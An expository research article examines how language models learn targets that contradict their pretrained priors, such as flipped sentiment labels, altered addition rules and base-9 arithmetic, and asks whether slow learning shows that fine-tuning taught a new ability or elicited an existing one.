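# Fine-tuning language models toward targets that contradict what they learned in pretraining

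## What fine-tuning against a model's prior is meant to show

A language model learns most of the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text during pretraining. Researchers can then fine-tune it on examples that contradict what it learned, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, sums in which "+" means something other than addition, or reversed conventions. They do this for comparison rather than to produce a useful model. Because the model seems bound to learn something it did not have before, the course of its learning might show what new learning looks like. Researchers could then judge whether a more useful round of training added an ability or only brought out one the model already had.

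### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. Developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with a broad range of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At each step, a language model predicts the next piece of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make the correct piece more probable. A model's *pretrained prior* is the set of answers it favours because of pretraining, before any fine-tuning on the task in question.

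Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. It usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target answer. The loss is near zero if the model already gives the target a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. After each batch of examples, the algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to change the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces it.

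In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave language models several classification tasks, including sentiment analysis, with three sets of labels. In the *default task*, the labels are correct and agree with the pretrained prior, so a favorable review is "positive". With *arbitrary labels*, a favorable review is "foo" and an unfavorable one is "bar", words that have no prior meaning for the task. *Flipped labels* consistently swap the two ordinary labels, so every favorable review becomes "negative". Flipped labels are one kind of *counterfactual target*, a consistent training target that contradicts the pretrained prior.

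Suppose that a base model reads a glowing review and, of the two permitted answers, gives "positive" a probability of 0.99. Its *log-odds* for "positive", the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are then ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Log-odds measure how strongly a prior favours one answer, and in this invented case they put the three training runs at very different starting points:

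| Labels | Target for a glowing review | Probability before fine-tuning | Loss (natural log) | Log-odds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | 0.99 | 0.01 | +4.6 |
| Arbitrary | "foo" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Flipped | "negative" | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |

The row for arbitrary labels is idealised, because a real base model would seldom answer "foo" or "bar" and must use some of its early training to learn that these are the permitted words. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) separates learning a format in this way from acquiring a capability, because learning the format alone can make loss fall rapidly early in training.

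Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels using in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their results may not hold for fine-tuning. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the two methods on 23 difficult language and reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, their smallest model reached 37.2% accuracy with in-context learning and 27.3% with fine-tuning. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning led by 50.7% to 37.6%.

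### Elicitation and teaching

*Elicitation* is fine-tuning that makes a model use an ability or knowledge it already had, while *teaching*, or new learning, gives it an ability or knowledge it lacked.

Whether training teaches an ability or elicits it depends on what counts as already having it. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, so a test of what it could produce in principle would include nearly everything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical criterion called accessible support, meaning the behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and optimisation. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviours more frequent, even if they were rare before, and creation, their word for teaching, if it brings unreachable behaviours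 within reach. The boundary therefore depends on the budget. A researcher who draws ten samples and another who draws ten thousand may classify the same training run differently, and both may be right by their own budgets.

The difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one matters first for capability evaluation, which tests what models can do, including what people could misuse them to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a dangerous ability is latent, people with few resources may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. Having to teach the ability is a higher and more predictable barrier. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance difference between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count*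 measures the information a model absorbs in training as excess description length (EDL), and reports that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less of it than teaching to comparable performance.

Whether fine-tuning draws on an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one also matters to people who supervise a model more capable than they are. If the strong model already has the ability, imperfect labels need only indicate which ability to use, and the model may become more accurate than its labels. If it lacks the ability, it has to learn it from the labels, including their errors. Weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, are based on the hope that the strong model already has the ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes the goal as extracting what the strong model already "knows" about the task.

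Higher accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether training taught the model a new ability or elicited one it already had. Suppose two models label reviews "foo" or "bar", and each scores 50% before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. One could already tell praise from complaint and only had to learn which label meant which, while the other learned from the training reviews which words go with praise. Donoway and colleagues note more generally that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before training, and that both elicitation and teaching can lower the loss as data accumulates. The size of the improvement doesn't distinguish them either because, as Li and Liu note, making a rare behaviour common can raise a benchmark score a great deal.

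Researchers could instead look inside the models with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Before fine-tuning, a probe might cleanly separate praise from complaint in one model but not in the other. That still wouldn't show whether the first model could use the separation to answer. Researchers therefore want a behavioural sign that doesn't require access to activations, and the obvious candidate is how quickly each model learns during fine-tuning.

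### The inference from slow learning

Research on factual knowledge gives some support to treating fine-tuning speed as a sign of what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted trivia questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model ever answered them correctly when sampled repeatedly with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It fitted the unknown facts substantially more slowly, although it had fitted them all after 50 epochs (passes through the data). They concluded that models struggle to acquire new facts in fine-tuning and mostly learn to use facts they already have.

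Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes it had produced correctly at least once in 50 samples before fine-tuning, and 11.4 epochs to learn the others. They used low-rank adapters, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller trainable matrices.

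In both studies the researchers checked what the model already knew before they measured how fast it learned. Someone who measures only the speed has to infer missing knowledge from slow learning. A counterfactual target appears to make that inference safe without the prior check, because the assumption is that a model that favours "positive" does not already have "negative".

1. The pretrained prior cannot supply the contradictory answer, because it favours the opposite one.
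2. When researchers fine-tune a model toward the contradictory answer, the model learns it slowly and partly reverts. (This *residual reversion* is the return of pretrained answers after fine-tuning, in some question formats, on new inputs or after further training.)
3. So the model had to learn something new, and the fine-tuning was teaching.
4. So where a model learns some other target quickly and keeps it, the fine-tuning was probably elicitation.

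A model that favours the opposite answer may still be able to supply the target answer, which the opening premise overlooks. An answer with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred samples. The in-context results show this more clearly. Wei and colleagues scored every model against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%. When they flipped all the labels in the prompt, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, with no change to its weights. That model could therefore give the contradictory answer before any fine-tuning. The smaller models' accuracy barely moved, so the premise may hold for them.

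The final step assumes that teaching a model something new is always slow, so quick learning can't be teaching. An experiment with flipped labels supports this rule only if the learning was slow *because* its content was new. If it was slow because the old answer was strong, then quick learning on another task shows only that the model had no strong contrary answer there, and it could still be learning something wholly new. Arbitrary labels are a small example. Pretraining is very unlikely to have taught a model that "foo" means praise, yet Wei and colleagues found that large models lost very little accuracy with such labels after 16 examples of each class. One may fairly object that learning a new name for an old category is too slight to count as gaining an ability, but the same objection applies to flipped labels, which also change only the names.

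### Rival explanations of slowness

A fine-tuned model may learn slowly or revert to its earlier behavior because it has to undo a confident answer, because it has to find out which rule applies, or because it lacks a computation it needs. Only the last cause means that the model had to gain an ability. These causes can also act together.

Undoing a confident answer is expensive even if the replacement was available all along. Li and Liu give a formula for training that rewards good answers and penalises departure from the base model. At the optimum, for any two answers a and b,

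log-odds of a over b after training = log-odds before training + (reward of a − reward of b) / β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the sentiment example, "negative" starts 4.6 behind, and the reward term must make up that whole deficit before the two answers are even level. Nothing in the sum refers to a new ability. Supervised fine-tuning has a different objective, but a similar debt. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied "confident conflicts", places in the training text where a model is sure of one token and the data demands another. These produce very large gradients, and fitting them takes substantial changes to the weights. When Diao and colleagues left the most extreme conflicts out of the loss, the damage that fine-tuning did to the model's general abilities almost disappeared.

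*FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, offers similar evidence. Models generalised worse from updates to existing knowledge than from new knowledge, and OpenAI's models averaged 10% on rephrased questions about updated code. The paper suggests that old knowledge has to be displaced. But when a function is renamed, the model also has to memorise a new name, so the 10% figure reflects both displacement and new learning. Learning new facts can also involve displacing wrong answers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) examined fine-tuning on facts about individuals who were absent from pretraining, and found that models were already overconfident in wrong answers about them and needed many training steps to correct this. Some of the slowness that Gekhman and colleagues measured on unknown facts may therefore come from having to undo wrong guesses.

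The model must also work out what the labels mean. A flipped label on a film review could mean that labels are swapped everywhere, that they are swapped only for films, or that this label is a mistake. In a toy model from Donoway and colleagues, a learner considers eight candidate rules equally likely and only one predicts the label it sees, so a single example removes all three bits of uncertainty. An ideal reasoner with a strong initial expectation needs more examples, but not many more. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a general flip, and labels are wrong 5% of the time under either rule. Each flipped example then multiplies the odds in favour of the flip by 19, so three examples make the flip more likely than not. Gradient descent is not an ideal reasoner, and its small steps may spread the same inference over many batches. Ambiguity about the rule would also explain some reversion,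 since a model that has settled on "films only" will give its old answers about restaurants even if it has learned what the training data contained.

The inference depends on the explanation that the model lacks a needed computation. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on average 15.3% of training examples remained unlearned after fine-tuning had converged. They traced the failures to five causes, including missing prerequisite knowledge and, separately, conflict with confident pretrained beliefs. When knowledge was missing, further pretraining on relevant documents followed by the same fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.4% to 14.1% on medical, legal and financial tests, while extra epochs of fine-tuning alone did little. This is good evidence that some slowness reflects a real gap, but it doesn't show how to recognise the gap from the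 learning curve. Improvement after further pretraining doesn't identify the cause either, because Xue and colleagues used the same remedy for conflicts.

How quickly a network learns a new task can depend on how its existing computations are arranged, as well as on whether it has them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took networks that had all mastered addition and trained them on subtraction, which uses the same internal components in a different combination. A network that concentrated its addition circuit in few neurons reached 90% accuracy on subtraction after 640 epochs. One that spread the circuit over many neurons needed 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 needed by a network trained from scratch, so its training speed alone would not show that it had already learned addition. Much of the faster network's advantage also came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused, so its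 speed reflected spare capacity as well as prior ability.

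## Choosing a target that contradicts the prior, and its controls

Two targets can contradict a model's prior equally strongly but leave very different amounts of its existing ability usable. Suppose a model favours 72 as the answer to "27 + 45". It has to give up that answer if "+" now means "add, then add 3 more", which makes 75 correct, or if the numerals are now in base 9, which makes 73 correct. Researchers can't interpret slow learning without first working out what else the model has to learn under each rule.

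### What the model can reuse

Targets that only rename the outputs demand the least of the model, because it can work out the old answer as before and then translate it. One example is flipped sentiment labels, where the translation is a single swap if there are two labels. Another is a version of addition in which the model writes each digit of its answer one higher, so that 72 becomes 83.

If the new rule renames the inputs, the model has to translate them before it computes, and correcting the result at the end may not be enough. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models a dictionary in which words stood for digits and operators, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" encoded the sum 34825 + 6071. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 always attempted the sum. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason at length before they answer,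 sometimes responded to the sentence instead. Five-digit addition is easy for such models, so these failures don't suggest that they lack the ability. Making "+" mean subtraction also renames an input, since the model already knows how to subtract.

A rule can instead add a step to a known computation. In the a + b + k rule, where k is a fixed number such as 3, the model can reuse all of addition, and the added step is also familiar.

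Base 9 changes part of the computation itself. The model still adds column by column, but it carries at nine instead of ten. In the units column of 27 + 45, seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three, so the model must write 3 and carry 1. For two-digit numerals, however, the model could get the base-9 answer by taking the decimal answer, adding 1 if the units column carries in base 9, and adding 10 if the tens column does. It could therefore learn base 9 as a correction to decimal addition, although it would have to work out when each correction applies. An invented table that gives an arbitrary result for every pair of digits would be closer to a new computation, because the model could reuse only the column method and the answer format.

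Training a model to replace a stored fact, for example to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, leaves the model's grammar and its knowledge of both names intact. But altered facts usually have no rule in common, so learning one doesn't help the model with the next. Researchers can test a changed fact only on rephrasings and consequences, whereas they can test a changed arithmetic rule on sums that were not in the training data.

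### Default tasks and their counterfactual partners

The paired design comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested four language models on 11 tasks, each in a default and a counterfactual version. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under conditions w, such as the number base. The two versions share the general procedure f and differ in w. If both are about equally hard, a drop in accuracy on the counterfactual version suggests that the model's method depends on the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues stated the conditions in the prompt and did no fine-tuning.

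A model might fail the counterfactual version only because it has misread or ignored the stated condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the condition. For base 9 they asked for the next whole number, which after 18 is 20. These were GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to reason step by step:

| Task | Changed condition | Default accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Comprehension check |
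|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Locating objects | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

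In the chess task, guessing would score 50%. The check matters more for weaker models. Google's PaLM 2 passed it only 53.5% of the time in base 9, so its near-zero score on base-9 sums is weak evidence about its ability to add.

A gap in the table may also mean that the counterfactual version is harder. Wu and colleagues note that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and that a model asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. A low score under a stated rule also doesn't prove that the model can't do the computation. GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples.

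On short tasks, the best models no longer show the gaps found in 2023. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models by giving them small programs and the formal rules of the programming language, then asking for the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction. Another gave the ordinary meanings to symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script. With the rules in one of two notations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on the standard version, 98% with swapped operators and 100% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 100%, 79% and 99%.

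The open model QwQ 32B scored 98% on the standard version, 7% with swapped operators and 86% with unfamiliar symbols. It could usually follow written rules for unfamiliar symbols, but almost always failed when the rules gave familiar symbols new meanings. Since the operations themselves were ordinary, this is good evidence that the old meanings interfered. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the gap again on longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median of nearly 800 lines, it scored 69% on the standard version and 39% with swapped operators.

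Smaller models still struggle with changed rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems came with contrary-to-fact rules, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) still uses number bases as a test, pairing ordinary sums with counterparts in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

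Whether a model appears to have an ability can depend on how many attempts it gets. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stated the carrying rule for base 7 in the prompt and drew 32 answers per problem from eight open reasoning models. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem, up to ten digits, at least once. In base-7 multiplication, 40% of problems on average remained unsolved, though multiplication is harder than addition in any base. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model was right on 8% of first attempts but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. By Li and Liu's criterion of what a model can produce within a finite budget, it already had that ability, but a researcher who looked only at first attempts would probably have concluded that it didn't.

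### Whether pretraining could have contained the target

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, wanted a target that a model could not have learned in pretraining, so that any success would have to come from fine-tuning. They argue that choosing rare inputs can't guarantee this. Any sensible problem, including one in base 9, has some chance of appearing in a very large collection of text. They therefore keep the input ordinary and change the answer. In symbols, the probability of meeting an input x together with an altered answer y′ is

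p(x, y′) = p(x) · p(y′ | x).

The input "27 + 45 =" may be common, but almost nobody continues it with 75. The second factor is therefore close to zero, so the pair is rare no matter how common the input is.

Choosing a target that contradicts the prior is a good way to avoid training examples that already appear in the pretraining data, but it can't rule them out. Chen and colleagues illustrate a contradictory rule with "4+6=12", which is correct in base 8 and could easily appear in text about octal arithmetic. They object to rare inputs because the probability that pretraining included them is never quite zero, and the same objection applies to altered answers.

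More seriously, a model can lack the pair and still have the ability. Pretraining text contains plenty of sums with three terms, such as "27 + 45 + 3 = 75". A model that can do those sums can already do every step of a + b + 3 and lacks only the habit of applying them to "27 + 45". So p(75 | "27 + 45 =") may be close to zero even though the probability of 75 is close to one when the prompt states the new rule. Chen and colleagues' argument concerns only the probability without the rule, but whether fine-tuning would count as elicitation depends much more on the probability with it.

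The new rule also contains little information. A learner that already suspects an added constant k can work out from "27 + 45 = 75" alone that k is 3. Permuted digits take more examples because the learner needs a new meaning for each digit, but the procedure is still to decode the digits, add them as usual and encode the result.

None of this undermines the original purpose of Chen and colleagues' targets, which was to test whether models that learned a false rule from bare sums would apply it to word problems. The models did, and text from pretraining is a poor explanation for matching wrong answers across a whole test set. The argument fails only if someone uses it to certify a known-negative case, meaning one where the ability is known to be absent, because a contradictory answer can't establish that by itself.

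### Measuring the prior before training

Researchers can measure directly how strongly a model favours its old answer. For each test prompt x, they compute the log-odds of the new answer against the old one:

s(x) = log p(new answer | x) − log p(old answer | x).

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The sum should include the token that ends the answer, because otherwise the probability of 72 will also include answers such as 725. If a model gives 72 a probability of 0.97 and 75 a probability of 0.0005, s is about −7.6 in natural logarithms. The prompt should have the same format as in fine-tuning, because a different format can change the probabilities.

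The average of s over many prompts shows where each target starts, and targets can start at different points for reasons unrelated to how hard the rule is to learn. If a model's mistakes tend to fall near the true sum, a target of 73 will start out more probable than a target of 60. The model might then learn 60 more slowly because it started out less probable, rather than because its rule is harder. The spread of s is therefore worth reporting along with its average, as is the total probability of answers other than the target and the true sum.

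The next measurement repeats the test with the new rule in the prompt, for example "In this exercise, a + b means a plus b plus 3". If the invented model now gives 75 a probability of 0.90 and 72 a probability of 0.08, s has risen from −7.6 to +2.4 with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning on this target would then mostly make the model apply by default a rule it can already follow when prompted.

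Researchers should run this test with direct answers if they plan to fine-tune on direct answers, since a model that can't do a calculation in one step may still be able to do it by writing out the steps. Further runs with written working, worked examples and repeated attempts show how far the ability extends. If a model passes a comprehension check but fails every run, that is reasonable evidence that it lacks the ability, though better prompting could still show otherwise.

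Stating the same rule for an unfamiliar symbol helps show whether a model fails because the rule is difficult or because the original symbol already has a meaning. If a model can apply "a ◇ b means a plus b plus 3" but fails when the symbol is "+", the old meaning of "+" is the likely obstacle. QwQ showed this pattern in the study by Thimmaiah and colleagues.

Unfamiliar symbols, however, also make a task harder. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models whether a program would run or break a rule, and which rule it would break. On short programs written by people, swapped operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 percentage points and new symbols lowered it by 32. The earlier benchmark's new symbols had lengthened its prompts, from a median of 81 tokens per short program to 142, but Marinov and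 colleagues found this large drop even with symbols of one token each. Part of the reason may be that the new symbols also replaced words such as "break" and "continue", which the swap left unchanged, and models had particular trouble with errors involving those words. Whatever the cause, a researcher who assumes that unfamiliar symbols add no difficulty will underestimate how much of the slowness comes from contradicting the prior.

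### Comparing the targets in one experiment

A two-digit addition experiment can compare these targets in separate training runs, or arms, that differ only in what the model has to learn. Each arm should use the same pairs of written numerals, containing only the digits 0 to 8 because base 9 has no digit 9. This leaves 5,184 ordered pairs. In 1,260 of them, no column carries in base 9, so the answer is written the same way in base 9 and base 10, as with 21 + 34 = 55. These pairs would teach the default rule in the base-9 arm. Removing them from all arms leaves 3,924 pairs.

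Writing every answer with three digits, such as 072 for 72, equalises answer length and gives every arm the same small format to learn. Keeping only sums with two-digit answers would also equalise length, but it would leave 756 pairs, and in every one of them the base-9 answer is exactly a + b + 1. The base-9 arm would then be another a + b + k arm.

Each arm needs the same number of training examples in the same order, and the same optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), batch size and number of steps. Problems such as 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 should both be in the training data or both in the test data, since a model that has seen one can answer the other by swapping the numbers. Answers should contain only the number. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes wrote "4 + 6 =" while solving a word problem, which recreated the expressions from training and could prompt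 the trained answer. They added training examples that asked for the answer directly.

Researchers should try the same range of learning rates (the size of each update) in every arm, with the same number of trials, and repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds. A learning rate chosen on the default arm may suit a model that has almost nothing to learn but be far too small for one that has to unlearn confident answers. Accuracy on new sums can't guide the choice for random labels, because there is no rule to generalise, but the speed at which the model fits its training data can serve as the criterion in every arm.

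Some rules may also be harder for any network to learn. Training a small network from random weights on each rule gives a rough check, because that network has no answer learned in pretraining to overcome. If it also learns base 9 more slowly than a + b + 3, the pretrained model's prior doesn't fully explain its slowness on base 9.

The table uses k = 3. In its permuted digits, each written digit from 2 to 9 means one less than usual, 1 means 9, and 0 keeps its meaning. So 27 + 45 means 16 + 34 = 50, which the model must write as 060.

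| Arm | Training example | What it controls for | What needs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27 + 45 = 072 | Learning the answer format when nothing contradicts the prior | Use the same three-digit format as in the other arms |
| Arbitrary symbol, ordinary sum | 27 ◇ 45 = 072 | Attaching a known operation to an unfamiliar symbol | Choose a one-token symbol and measure what the model already expects it to mean |
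| Arbitrary symbol, new rule | 27 ◇ 45 = 075 | Learning a + b + 3 without having to override "+" | Use the same k as in the a + b + k arm |
| Permuted digits | 27 + 45 = 060 | Translating inputs and outputs around ordinary addition | Keep 0 unchanged, so that no numeral starts with zero |
| a + b + k | 27 + 45 = 075 | Overriding the old answer when the new one needs only familiar steps | Repeat with other values of k |
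| Base 9 | 27 + 45 = 073 | Changing when to carry, as well as overriding the old answer | Leave out sums without a base-9 carry, and report accuracy with the rule stated |
| Random labels | 27 + 45 = 118 | Memorising separate answers when there is no rule to learn | Shuffle the default answers once and keep them fixed during training |

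## Training on flipped labels

Models given flipped labels only have to swap two words, but they tend to learn the swap slowly or incompletely. Most of the evidence comes from in-context learning rather than fine-tuning.

### Flipped examples in the prompt

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models follow flipped examples. Averaged over six two-class tasks, Google's PaLM models gave the flipped answer as much as 69% of the time. But Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, never gave it clearly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even with 540 billion parameters, so size wasn't the only thing that mattered. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, didn't either. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes their conclusion about size partly circular.

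Instruction tuning had not destroyed the ability to follow flipped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM for a few thousand steps or fewer on prompts whose labels were arbitrary symbols. Accuracy on flipped labels then rose by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points in the largest. It is hard to describe this as learning to flip, since the training included no flipped labels. Average accuracy was still no better than guessing, but it matched or exceeded that of the PaLM models before instruction tuning.

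*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples in each prompt and again found that larger models were more easily swayed by flipped labels. Wei and colleagues regard this as a strength, but the 2024 paper treats the flipped labels as noise. In that setting it is a weakness, because a model that follows deliberate flips may also follow labeling mistakes.

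Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, recorded probabilities as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can hide how unsure a model remains. They tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. The models learned default labels fastest, arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly, and flipped labels slowest. Swapping "A" and "B" made little difference, which suggests that these labels were neutral.

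With flipped labels, accuracy rose well above chance, but the models stayed less certain than with default labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On film reviews, with the longest prompts, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion one. On sentences from financial news, the increase was 0.40 for both, so it wasn't always smaller for the larger model. Because the curves had levelled off as the prompts grew longer, Kossen and colleagues concluded that more examples were unlikely to close the gap.

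Even so, the pretrained preference didn't always determine the models' answers. In another test, the labels switched from default to flipped partway through the prompt. The models' predictions began to change at once, and when the prompt contained equal numbers of default and flipped labels, the models favored the flipped ones, which came later in the prompt.

A curve that looks flat may also still be rising. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples in a prompt as evidence that adds to an initial preference. If a is the log-odds of the old label, their formula without its term for steering the model's activations is

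a = a₀ − γN^(1−α),

where a₀ is the value with no examples, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. Suppose that a₀ = 4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The two labels draw level after 16 examples, and a reaches −4 after 64. A model with no initial preference would reach −4 after only 16. With a smaller γ or a larger α, the curve can look flat while the model is still unsure.

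The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results when prompts pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward unusual personas. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results on a sentiment task with three permuted labels.

### Conflicting results for small models

Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that small models ignore flipped examples, and two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about it. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight flipped examples on each of eight tasks. He concluded, mainly from a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition, that prompts can't make models of this size adopt flipped labels.

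The rate could not have been anything else. Krishna Kumar defines it as the probability that a prediction matches both the true label y* and the label φ(y*) that the flipped examples call for:

P[prediction = y* and prediction = φ(y*)].

One prediction can match both y* and φ(y*) only if φ(y*) = y*, but none of his rules leaves a label unchanged. They swap the labels in the two-label tasks and replace each label with the next one in a cycle in the tasks with three or four labels. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the flip perfectly or ignored it.

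Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more informative, because in a two-label task every wrong answer under the ordinary labels is correct under the flipped ones. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B classified 90.5% of film reviews correctly with no examples. With eight flipped examples, its accuracy fell to 37.4%, so it gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time. The instruction-tuned version did so 52.6% of the time, and Gemma-3-4B only 18.4%.

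A model can score low without following the flipped labels. On a hate speech task, Gemma-3-1B gave the flipped answer 64.1% of the time after eight flipped examples, but with no examples it had already been wrong on 69.8% of the texts.

The test was also hard because each prompt included an instruction to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, and a model had to disobey it to follow the flipped examples. Eight examples may also have been too few, since the base LLaMA model's accuracy was 66.4% with four flipped examples and still falling quickly at eight.

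Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models with about a billion parameters could learn flipped labels from a prompt. They tested three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids. A state-space model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text it has read, whereas a transformer uses attention to look back at every earlier token. They consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one, in both the examples and the test questions. All seven models did better with flipped examples than with no examples, and the models with attention gained the most.

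However, a model with a strong prior starts far below chance on flipped labels. If it is 80% accurate on an ordinary two-label task, it scores 20% on the flipped version before seeing any examples, and it can gain 30 points just by guessing at random. The gains Wang and colleagues report therefore show that the examples weakened the old answers, but a gain alone doesn't show that a model adopted the new ones. Together, the two studies suggest that some small models partly follow flipped labels.

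*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used in-context learning to detect illicit promotion, found that meaningless labels performed poorly, as did inverted ones. When there were many categories, the original labels outperformed the meaningless ones at every number of examples.

### Flipped labels in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a flip with very few examples. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, trained RoBERTa-large, a model that predicts missing words, on 16 favorable and 16 unfavorable sentences from film reviews. They added "It was" and a blank to each sentence and chose which word the model should put there for each class. For comparison, they also trained the model in the usual way, with a new output layer that started from random weights. The results are averages over five random draws of the data, with training settings chosen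 separately for each draw:

| Word for a favorable sentence | Word for an unfavorable sentence | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
| cat | dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog | cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible | great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| None (new output layer) | None (new output layer) | 81.4% | 3.8 |

Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, but the model still gave the flipped answer to 83.2% of new sentences after only 32 training examples. Accuracy was about the same with the new output layer, which had no old answer to overcome. The differences were larger on a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 77.2% with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in their ordinary roles, 60.6% when the three words were swapped, and 48.4% with a new output layer. Misleading words were a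 better starting point on this task than an untrained layer, but the new layer also read from a different position in the network, so the prior wasn't the only difference.

The words "cat" and "dog" weren't fully neutral either. Swapping them changed accuracy by 5.3 points, more than half the drop from the real flip. Researchers who use arbitrary labels should therefore train with both assignments and average the results. Here the average is about 89%, which would mean that roughly 4 of the 9.5 points lost in the flip came from losing helpful words and the rest from contradiction. That split is very uncertain because there were only five draws and the standard deviations were large.

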